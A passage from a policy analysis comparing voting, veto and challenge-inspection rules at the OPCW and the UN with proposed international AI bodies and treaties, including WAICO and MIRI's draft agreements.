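| Annual budget | Needs two-thirds of those voting in the plenary | No, but a large contributor can withhold its payment |

### Voting to start an inspection or to stop one

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of another state even if it has no seat on the OPCW's council. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they may do only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors are due.

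The nuclear test-ban treaty takes the opposite approach. An on-site inspection would need approval from at least 30 of its council's 51 members.

Under a three-quarters rule, a 15-member council can stop an inspection only if 12 members vote to do so. If inspections needed majority approval instead, eight members would have to vote to start one.

| | Three-quarters needed to stop it | Majority needed to approve it |
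|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 12 to stop | 8 to start |
| How many members can change the outcome by withholding their votes | 4 can save the inspection | 8 can block the inspection |
| The same, if accuser and accused are both on the council and cannot vote | 2 others can save it | 6 others can block it |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the inspection | Hurts the inspection |
| Effect of a veto over the council's decision | Its holder can save any inspection | Its holder can block any inspection |

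If every member decided its vote by tossing a coin, the inspection would go ahead 98% of the time under the first rule and 50% under the second. A leading state with a veto can keep inspectors out of its own laboratories and its allies' when the council has to approve inspections. If the council can only stop inspections, the state can use its veto to ensure that an inspection of its rival goes ahead.

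The first rule also protects a leading state with few allies. Suppose the United States has five allies on the council and China has two, with six members unaligned, and neither leader may vote on a case between them. If approving an inspection takes eight votes, the United States needs support from only three unaligned members, while China needs all six. If blocking an inspection takes 12 votes, either country's request goes ahead as long as its allies stay loyal. China could therefore have good reason to accept this rule, even though it makes inspections on Chinese territory hard to prevent.

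Both leaders would still worry about what inspectors might learn. The Convention addresses this mainly by letting the inspected state protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the Convention, and propose alternatives to full access. If the council later finds that a member abused the inspection procedure, it must consider making that member pay some of the costs. These safeguards would matter more for AI, because a few files copied from a laboratory could be worth billions of dollars. Twelve hours' notice may be too long, since an operator could halt a training run and delete the records in less time.

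### A right that no state has used

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for missions designed for specific cases, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

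Governments have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments may hold back because a request can reveal their intelligence, invite a counter-request, or help to clear a guilty state if inspectors find nothing. The right to request an inspection could still deter some cheating, but its long disuse makes this hard to judge.

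OPCW staff cannot open an investigation unless a member asks for one. In October 2025, Fernando Arias, then the director-general, told the council that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" into the use of chemical weapons, however credible the allegation. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but there was no official OPCW investigation, as Wasil noted in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). Two years later, the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* was still asking other members to support an OPCW effort to identify those responsible.

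Members can also make inspections harder without voting. By May 2025, 51 had not designated the points of entry inspectors would use, 107 had given the OPCW no information on radio frequencies, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. The Convention requires members to settle these matters in advance, but they have evidently faced little pressure to do so. An AI agreement could make a state's seat or voting rights depend on completing such arrangements.

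### Changing the technical limits

The Convention's lists of chemicals and most of its inspection procedures are in annexes, which governments can change without national ratification. Under Article XV, the director-general has 60 days to assess a proposed change, and the council has 90 days to recommend adopting or rejecting it. If the council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes and normally binds every member 180 days later. If any member objects, the plenary decides at its next session by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

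A leading state can therefore delay a technical change but not veto it, and it must comply even if it voted against the change. Governments made this easier to accept by limiting what the procedure covers. It applies to the lists of chemicals and otherwise only to administrative and technical matters, and it cannot alter the detailed rules for challenge inspections.

The procedure was slow when governments used it to add Novichok nerve agents to the list. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions in October 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, and Russia later proposed its own. The plenary approved additions in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. Two months later the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok agent that was not on the list, as Quinn and Masterson pointed out in *States Censure Syria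 for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021). The attack was still illegal because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. An AI agreement could likewise combine a general prohibition with specific limits, so that an outdated list would not leave dangerous work unregulated.

Even so, a limit on computing power could be out of date before it took effect. At its recent rate of growth, the world's AI computing capacity would increase about sevenfold in the 20 months that the Novichok change took. Better training methods would make the problem worse by letting developers build a more capable model with the same number of chips.

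The agreement could let the secretariat change some limits itself. Wasil and colleagues suggested that AI may need institutions that adapt quickly and have strong in-house technical expertise. But a leading state would then have to let international officials decide whether its companies could continue a training run. Its control would again depend on the council's powers. If the council had to approve each change, either leading state could block it with a veto, but if the council could only overturn changes, either state could use its veto to keep one in place.

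Negotiators could separate urgent changes from lasting ones. The secretariat could tighten a limit immediately, within a range set by the treaty, but the change would lapse after 60 days unless the council confirmed it. Each leader would keep a say over permanent limits but could not block temporary ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also includes emergency powers. The main objection is that even a short halt to a large project is expensive, and officials could be wrong about the danger.

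Such powers also require staff who understand the technology. The OPCW normally limits inspectors to seven years' service, and its secretariat has said this makes it hard to keep specialist skills. In November 2024 the plenary allowed the secretariat to rehire former inspectors. An AI inspectorate would find recruitment even harder because it would compete with companies that pay far more.

### Syria, from investigation to punishment

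Russia could protect Syria at some stages of the chemical weapons case but not at others. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian and American support, set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. According to the American ambassador, its investigators blamed Bashar al-Assad's government for three attacks and Islamic State for one.

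In February 2017, nine of the Security Council's 15 members voted for sanctions on 21 Syrian people, companies and organisations, but Russia and China vetoed them, according to the United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution*. Russia called the evidence uncorroborated. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained because they did not find it strong enough.

Russia then used its veto to end the investigation. On 16 November 2017, 11 members voted to extend the mechanism's mandate, but Russia vetoed the draft. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, and the investigators had to stop work (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). The other members could not keep the team in place because its mandate came from the Security Council.

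At the OPCW, where Russia has no veto, members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify who carried out chemical attacks. Its new Investigation and Identification Team found in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three such attacks in March 2017. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its chemical weapons and resolve 19 outstanding issues, and recommended that the plenary act if Syria failed to do so. Director-General Arias reported that October that Syria had not met the demands.

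The plenary suspended Syria's rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The two-thirds rule counted only votes for and against, so opponents would have needed 44 votes to defeat the proposal. They would have had enough if the states that abstained had voted with them.

The OPCW suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the organisation. The suspension does not seem to have changed Assad's behaviour. Inspectors gained access to previously undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

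The original decision kept the suspension in place until the director-general reported that Syria had completed every required measure. In November 2025, however, the plenary authorised the council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) added that this set no precedent. The council restored the rights in July 2026 to reward the new government's cooperation, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Qatar had proposed the decision with 66 co-sponsors, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Yet ten days before the council restored the rights, 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still unresolved, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. A political body can ease its own conditions. That was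 probably sensible here, but it could also help a leading AI state that other governments were eager to win back.

If an AI agreement sends serious violations to the Security Council, the United States and China will have vetoes over binding sanctions even if the agreement itself gives them none. Britain, France and Russia will have the same protection, whatever their AI capability, but India and Japan will not. When either leader asks for a further veto, other governments should count its Security Council veto as a concession they have already made.

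They could also reduce the agreement's dependence on the Security Council by including penalties that its own members can impose. Suspension would hurt a leading state more than it hurt Syria, because the leading state would lose its reserved seat and any extra voting power. Members could agree in advance to stop supplying chips or equipment to a violator, but this would work only if the suppliers, including the United States itself, were willing to do it.

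### Voting on one's own case

Syria voted against its own suspension, as the Convention allows. Without its vote, the result would have been 87 to 14. Barring a member from voting on its own case rarely changes the outcome unless that member has a veto.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, including through regional organisations, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The Charter does not define "party" or "dispute", so members can argue that the rule does not apply to them. The usual example of a state following it is from 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

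Even strict use of this rule would not have helped with Syria, because Syria had no seat on the Security Council and Russia, which protected it, was not formally a party to the case. An agreement cannot sensibly bar every state friendly to the accused from voting, so to prevent such protection it would have to remove the veto from findings of violation altogether.

The Convention's rule for challenge inspections is narrower than the Charter's but much clearer. It excludes the accuser and the accused from one specified decision, so nobody has to interpret the word "dispute". Both may take part when the council later reviews the inspectors' report. Because a state is excluded only from the vote on its own case, other states are also less tempted to accuse it just to silence it.

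An AI agreement would also need to adjust its voting threshold. Suppose the United States accuses China before a council of 15 where decisions need nine votes and both leaders normally have vetoes. If neither may vote but the threshold stays at nine, all nine votes must come from the other 13 members. Only seven of those members would have been needed if both leaders had voted in favour. Keeping the threshold at 60% of eligible members would lower it to eight.

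Either leader might refuse to give up its vote when the vote matters most to it. But it might agree to be excluded from decisions on inspections and findings if it could still vote on penalties. The Soviet Union drew a similar distinction in 1946 between the inspectors' daily work and the response to violations.

### Money and the director-general

A government can weaken an inspectorate without winning a vote, by not paying its contributions. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, and the remaining €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the gap. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff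 that operational work, including deployments to Syria, would pause in December.

The United States has cut payments to several international bodies, so this doesn't show that it wanted to stop a particular inspection. But its single vote could not have achieved the same effect, since blocking a council decision takes 14 members. The Convention offers little protection, because a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years' contributions.

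The danger would be greater for an AI agreement funded like the UN, because the United States and China would together provide 42% of the budget. The OPCW has now used up its €8 million reserve, which equals about five weeks' spending. An AI inspectorate could ask for payment a year in advance, build a much larger reserve, or cap each state's share at perhaps 10%. A cap would require other governments to pay more, but it would weaken the leaders' claim that their money entitles them to extra votes.

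A major funder can also put financial pressure on the head of the organisation. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997, and members reappointed him without opposition in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors while the United States was considering war. The United States also warned that it might withhold its contribution, which was about 22% of the budget.

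In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence failed in the council because only 17 of the 41 members supported it, far short of two-thirds. The United States then turned to a special session of the plenary, which removed Bustani in April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil were among those voting against. In 2003, more than a year after his removal, the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages.

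The funding threat probably influenced some of the governments that abstained, though others may have doubted Bustani's management. The voting rule also mattered, because the council required the votes of two-thirds of all its members, while the plenary counted only votes for and against. A third of the OPCW's 145 members were therefore enough to remove its head.

The risk grows with the staff's powers. If inspections start automatically and the secretariat can tighten technical limits, a leading state that cannot control individual decisions has more reason to seek control over the official who makes them. A single fixed term would at least free that official from having to please large contributors to be reappointed. Negotiators could also require two-thirds of all members to support a dismissal. That rule would have required 97 votes in 2002, about twice as many as the United States obtained.

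## AI bodies that exist and designs that have been proposed

No AI body that governments have set up so far can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model, and none gives a leading AI state extra power. Proposals for stronger bodies differ sharply on how much power leading states should have. Two of the most detailed proposals come from the same research institute. One would give five states reserved seats without a veto, and the other would give the United States and China a veto over almost everything.

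### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. The UN invites applications, the secretary-general proposes 40 names, considering regional and gender balance, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can each supply at most 5% of the panel, the same as any other country.

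In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first panel by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, although the panel includes two Americans. The panel reviews the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year, and under the resolution it must not prescribe policy.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting open to every UN member, and companies, academics and campaigners can also take part. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. It held its first session in July 2026. It produces summaries of the discussion, not binding decisions, so extra votes would matter little there. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

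The UN panel's limit of two members per nationality could still be useful in a stronger agreement. If independent experts had to decide which states count as leading, the limit would stop either leader from dominating the decision. But the UN panel has no right to demand data from companies or governments, and a panel that ranked states by computing power would need that right.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

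China's own initiative goes further, because it has a founding treaty, a budget and a voting rule. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures two weeks later, by Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than the two groups combined.

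Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists the first 29 signatories. Eight more signed later, bringing the total to 37, with 15 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and four from Eastern Europe and the Caucasus. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have signed. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU country are not on the list, and neither is any place that controls an essential step in making AI chips. By most measures of AI capability, China is the only leading state in the organisation.

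The WAICO agreement comes into force after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first state to ratify, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. The agreement then needed two more ratifications.

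According to Magliveras's description of the main clauses, WAICO has only two organs, a secretariat and a Council. Despite its name, the Council is a plenary, because it takes decisions in sessions of all the member states. Two-thirds of the members must be present for it to act. It tries to reach consensus first, and if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The clauses he describes contain no reserved seats, weighted votes or veto.

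With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend. If only 26 came and all voted, 18 could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes in favour, and any 13 members could block it. China could neither pass nor block a decision by itself.

The rule works differently while membership is small. Magliveras warns that if only three states have ratified, two can hold a meeting and one vote in favour could carry a decision. This could happen only if the other state abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. But his broader concern is fair, because the agreement leaves the Council to settle the chairperson's powers and the detailed financial rules. The first few states to ratify, which will include China, could settle these before most of the founding members have a vote.

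The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies. Members could presumably use this power to create a small executive committee with reserved seats, without amending the agreement. States that value WAICO's equal votes should watch its rules of procedure as closely as the treaty.

Money is another possible source of influence. WAICO bases its members' contributions on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, with possible adjustments for development and ability to pay. Magliveras saw no obvious reason for this choice, but it narrows the differences between members' contributions. Countries in the Union's highest class pay 50 times as much as those in its lowest ordinary class, and 100 times as much as those in the class for the least developed countries. In the regular UN budget, the largest contributor pays about 22,000 times as much as the smallest.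 WAICO's scale should therefore make it less dependent on Chinese assessed contributions than the UN's would.

WAICO can also accept voluntary money from governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. As host and founder, China is well placed to give more than its assessed share, and the condition against distortion would be hard to apply to a donor the staff had come to rely on.

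China's acceptance of a single vote in WAICO is weak evidence of what it would accept from an inspectorate, because WAICO covers only civilian AI and its main tasks are training people, matching suppliers with customers, and aligning standards. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might eventually adopt binding principles. China could then be bound by a two-thirds vote it had lost, and might regret not having a stronger position. States that join later need the Council's approval, so 13 of the 38 founding members could keep the United States out if it applied.

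### Fifteen seats and no veto

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that using current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks, would lead to human extinction. The draft treaty published with the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban the development of superintelligence and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that governments would probably divide the contents among several treaties.

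The new agency would have considerable power over companies. The treaty prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP require a report to the agency beforehand, and the agency can refuse or pause them. These limits would affect the leading states immediately. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its other proposal.

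Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty gives the agency the same three organs as the IAEA and the OPCW. Each state has one vote in the plenary, and each of the council's 15 members has one vote in the council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold a council seat, and the plenary elects the other ten members for two-year terms with equitable geographic representation.

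| Decision | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | Majority of the council |
| Appoint or recall the director-general | Two-thirds of the council |
| Exempt an activity, such as medical AI, from the training limits | Two-thirds of the council |
| Change a technical definition or safeguard | Consensus for 24 hours, then a majority of those present and voting |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | Director-general alone, for 30 days |
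| Revise an annex | Plenary, on the council's recommendation |

The five permanent members are guaranteed seats but have no other special power. If all 15 members vote, eight votes are enough to send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre, even if all five permanent members object. The ten elected members could also appoint the director-general on their own, because that takes a two-thirds majority, or ten of 15 votes.

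Using the Security Council's list spares negotiators from ranking states by AI capability, but the list reflects the outcome of the Second World War. It guarantees a seat to Russia, which had no notable model in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, while South Korea, third in that count, would have to win an election. The list would also be as hard to revise as the UN Charter. Even if India became a permanent member of the Security Council, the draft treaty would still guarantee only five seats.

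The drafters left the division of the ten elected seats to an annex, though that division could affect the outcome of a close vote. The table compares two possible divisions, one following the regional pattern of the Security Council's ten elected seats and the other proportional to the number of OPCW members in each region.

| Region | Permanent members | Elected seats, Security Council pattern | Elected seats, by number of states | Total under each |
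|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western group | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 or 4 |
| Asia | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 2 |
| Africa | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 or 3 |
| Latin America | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 or 2 |

An inspection needs eight votes, so moving one seat from the Western group to Asia could easily decide a case between the United States and China. The plenary can revise annexes on the council's recommendation, so later members could revisit the allocation of seats without the kind of ratification that has held up the IAEA's amendment. That favors a region whose AI industry is growing over one that expects to lose a seat.

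Article III is also vague about majorities. Technical changes require a majority of members present and voting, but the wording for inspections is only "a majority". The council can meet with ten of its 15 members. If a majority means a majority of the votes cast, six votes could approve an inspection at such a meeting, instead of eight. Seven votes, a minority of the whole council, could dismiss the director-general. José Bustani lost his post at the OPCW because of a similar gap, so a real treaty would need to close it.

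The quorum gives the five permanent members a little extra protection. If all five stayed away and persuaded one elected member to do the same, only nine members would be left and the council could not meet. But the five would have to act together, and the United States and China would rarely both want to stop the same decision.

The draft also gives the director-general an emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of computing cluster that the agency monitors, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Article III does not specify whether the director-general could then issue the same order again. If so, repeated orders could keep a change in force indefinitely without a vote. The council could respond by recalling the director-general, but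 that takes a two-thirds vote, so six members could block it.

Ordinary approvals give the staff further influence. A planned training run in the monitored range may go ahead if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice. A government can appeal to the director-general or the council against excessive delay. A leading state whose company was waiting would then need the support of a majority of the council.

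### Two seats and two vetoes

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement with the same purpose as the book's draft treaty and many of the same technical limits, but a very different structure. Its Executive Council begins with only the United States and China, and it decides unanimously.

They gave two main reasons for this. First, the United States and China are the states whose participation is essential to any AI agreement, so its rules should reflect that. Second, an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer parties have to approve each change. They want changes to be quick because better training methods keep making a given amount of computing power more dangerous.

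They do not think two states are enough to make the ban work. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. So they want almost every country to join, and they expect American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions to bring the others in. The other members would accept all the restrictions but have no vote on changes to them.

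The United States and China would each have a veto over most of what the organisation does.

- The council approves challenge inspections, budgets and policies, and appoints the director-general.
- Either state can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's equivalent of a secretariat.
- Amendments need consensus in the council.
- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, wherever it takes place.

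The last rule has the widest reach. Under it, a Brazilian university would need consent from an American and a Chinese official for a medium-sized training run, but Brazil would have no formal say over runs in either country. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, by contrast, report to an organisation in which the inspected state can at least vote or stand for election.

The United States and China can each also block a challenge inspection of their own territory, because the council must approve inspections unanimously. Either could do the same for an accused state outside the council that it wanted to protect. The summary says that the council may act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but it could hardly be neutral when one of its two members was accusing the other.

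The agreement partly makes up for this by relying less on its council than the OPCW does. The United States and China commit to checking on each other with their own intelligence services. If a state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may respond with trade restrictions, an appeal to the Security Council or, in an emergency, a narrow cyber or military attack. The council then decides whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but the United States and China could each veto a verdict on their own attack. If the council deadlocks, these two countries can still use their own power, but that does little for weaker countries.

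The vetoes could undermine the emergency power. As in the book's draft, the director-general can tighten important limits for up to 30 days. After that, both leaders have to agree to keep the measure, so either can end it by doing nothing. According to MIRI's summary, council members can also veto the technical body's decisions, but the summary doesn't make clear whether a single member could strike down an emergency limit on its first day. If so, the power would be useless when the danger came from a leading state's own company.

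The plan for enlarging the council has become more tentative. In the November 2025 report, Scher and colleagues expected that other states with significant power or influence over AI development might be included. The May 2026 summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China. The summary is an informal abridgement, so the new wording may not reflect a deliberate change of policy. But it fits the authors' preference for a small group and gives a rising AI state less reason to expect a seat.

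Under a unanimity rule, every new member gets a veto. If each member were as likely to vote yes as no, a council of two would pass 25% of proposals, a council of three 12.5%, and a council of five about 3%. The United States and China would therefore have good reason to limit the council to two members.

MIRI expects governments to adopt the agreement in stages. The first step in its summary is a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels between senior officials come next, then advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiated limits. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit the second step. Other countries join near the end, after the two leading states have written the terms.

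### Certifying countries and controlling chips

Some designs rely less on a council's votes and more on what non-members would lose. In 2024, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that members use it safely.

The agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. Belfield lists ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members, nearly all of them American allies. The members would first run tests together, then agree on safeguards at the international AI summits, then monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres.

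A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on countries to comply by allowing only those that met the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced AI chips. Certification would therefore be the agency's most important decision, because a country refused a certificate could lose access to the hardware its industry needed, regardless of its vote in the plenary.

If the agency copied the IAEA's voting rules as well as its purpose, leading states would have designated seats but no veto. The United States and the other countries in the chip supply chain would also have power outside the votes, because it would be up to them to withhold chips. They could refuse to supply a country the agency had approved, or keep supplying a friendly country it had rejected. China's position would be weaker while it depended on imported chips and equipment. It would also be joining an organisation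 whose safeguards American allies had largely written, much as the states outside MIRI's council would be accepting American and Chinese terms.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting international standards of AI oversight. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to them. Large markets such as the EU and India would have more influence than under Belfield's chip agreement, because uncertified countries would risk losing customers as well as chip supplies.

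The proposal draws on three existing organisations with very different rules. ICAO, for aviation, and the IMO, for shipping, have nearly universal memberships that elect their councils. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members and decides by consensus. Banks around the world treat countries on its blacklist with caution, whether or not those countries helped write the standards. An AI organisation modelled on ICAO would let all its members choose who runs it, while one modelled on the task force would give every founding member a veto and leave other countries to follow the rules.

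Certification would also be hard to enforce against the largest countries. Members could refuse a certificate to a small economy with little harm to themselves, but refusing one to the United States or China would require every member to stop buying that country's AI products. Many governments would probably look for a way to avoid that, so a leading state might escape punishment even without a formal veto.

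### Joint projects and an American-led body

An agreement could also have its members build advanced AI together, which raises the question of who controls the project. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued for this approach in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across almost all intellectual tasks. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, appealed to them because a few countries founded it quickly on interim terms that gave the United States control at first and included a promise to renegotiate.

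Intelsat is a closer model for a joint AI project than for an inspectorate. Members of a joint project would contribute money, chips and electricity, so they could base votes on shares of the investment, as Intelsat did. The promise to renegotiate is the difficult part, because a country that held most of the votes in a project close to AGI would have much more to lose by sharing them than the United States had at Intelsat, and its partners might have little bargaining power left by then.

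Belfield also proposed a joint project, a partnership between the United States, its allies and their AI companies that would take over the largest training runs. It would start with a pilot, expand gradually and absorb competing projects, and it would make agreements with adversaries last. China would therefore negotiate from outside the project. Weighted votes could share power fairly among the allies without reassuring China.

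OpenAI has supported an American-led international AI body that would include China. In May 2026, as President Trump arrived in Beijing, its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to help establish one. He suggested linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes elsewhere, and compared the result to the IAEA. Fox Business, which relayed the remarks from Bloomberg in *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, noted that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept a Chinese role in setting global rules.

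Lehane's reported remarks did not specify seats, voting rules or inspection powers. His descriptions of the body as "US-led" and as like the IAEA are also hard to reconcile. At the IAEA, the United States has a secure seat on the Board but only one vote. If "US-led" means more than that, perhaps a permanent American head or a deciding vote, China would join on worse terms than it has at the IAEA. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because it is one of the companies the body would oversee.

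### The designs side by side

The table lists the existing bodies alongside the proposals. Where a proposal names a model to follow but its own rule isn't clear, the table shows what copying that model would mean.

| Body or design | Membership | Reserved seats | Voting rule | Who can block | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | None; at most two members per nationality | Assembly appoints the experts | No single state can block the list | New panel every three years |
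| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | None | No binding decisions | Nothing to block | Through the General Assembly |
| WAICO | Open to all; 38 founding members | None | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | 13 of 38 if all vote | Council adopts its own procedures and admits new members |
| If Anyone Builds It | Open to all | Five of 15, for the Security Council's permanent members | One vote each; majority for inspections | Eight of 15 if all attend | Plenary revises annexes on the council's recommendation |
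| MIRI | Led by two states; others join later | Both council seats, for the United States and China | Unanimity | Either leader | Consensus of the council; review every three years |
| Belfield's agency | Grows from the safety institutes' network | If like the IAEA, for the most advanced states | If like the IAEA, one vote each | If like the IAEA, no single state | In stages, from tests to inspections |
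| Trager and colleagues | Countries seeking certification | If like ICAO, for the main industry states | If like ICAO, one vote each; if like the task force, consensus | From nobody alone to every member | Standards change as governments agree on the risks |
| Joint project like Intelsat | Small founding group | Depends on investment | Weighted by investment | At first, the United States | Renegotiation after an interim period |
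| OpenAI's suggestion | Global, including China | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Under one of the two detailed drafts from MIRI's circle, the United States and China can be outvoted on any question, while under the other, neither can be outvoted on anything important. Neither draft uses an intermediate arrangement, such as a veto limited to penalties, a separate count of the leading states' votes, or a rule that lets the United States and China block a decision only if they act together. The drafts also don't set out a test of AI capability that a third country could pass to gain a seat.

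Suppose the United States suspects that a Chinese company is training a prohibited model in a rented data centre in Malaysia. WAICO could not investigate, although both China and Malaysia have signed its agreement. Under the book's draft treaty, the United States would need eight votes on the council if everyone attended, and Malaysia might have no seat. Under MIRI's agreement, China could refuse the inspection, and the United States would have to rely on spies, sanctions or force. Under Belfield's chip agreement, suppliers could threaten to stop supplying Malaysia, which would put more pressure on Malaysia than on the company responsible.

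MIRI's summary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model for challenge inspections, and the book's draft treaty borrows the OPCW's three organs. But both require the council to approve an inspection before it can start, while the Convention lets it go ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The approval requirement may be meant to protect states from frivolous or hostile requests. However, both proposals drop the part of the Convention that makes inspections hardest to block, even though the agreement is meant to catch secret training runs before they finish.

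## Why leading states join and why others consent

The two drafts linked to MIRI differ on what would bring the United States and China into an AI agreement. One offers each country a guaranteed seat, on the assumption that this is enough, while the other gives each a veto. History doesn't clearly support either approach, because leading states have turned down generous terms and accepted modest ones.

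### Leaders that joined and leaders that stayed out

| Agreement | What it offered leading states | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1919 | Permanent seats on a council that decided unanimously | The United States never joined |
| United Nations, 1945 | Permanent seats and vetoes | All five permanent members joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No date by which they had to give up nuclear weapons | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined at the start, France and China only in 1992 |
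| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Council seats for large industries, no veto | All five permanent members of the Security Council joined |
| Seabed Authority, revised terms of 1994 | A reserved seat and a share in a blocking group for the United States | The United States has never ratified |

The UN is the best evidence that extra power affects whether leading states join, since the great powers refused to sign without their vetoes. The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan is also consistent with this.

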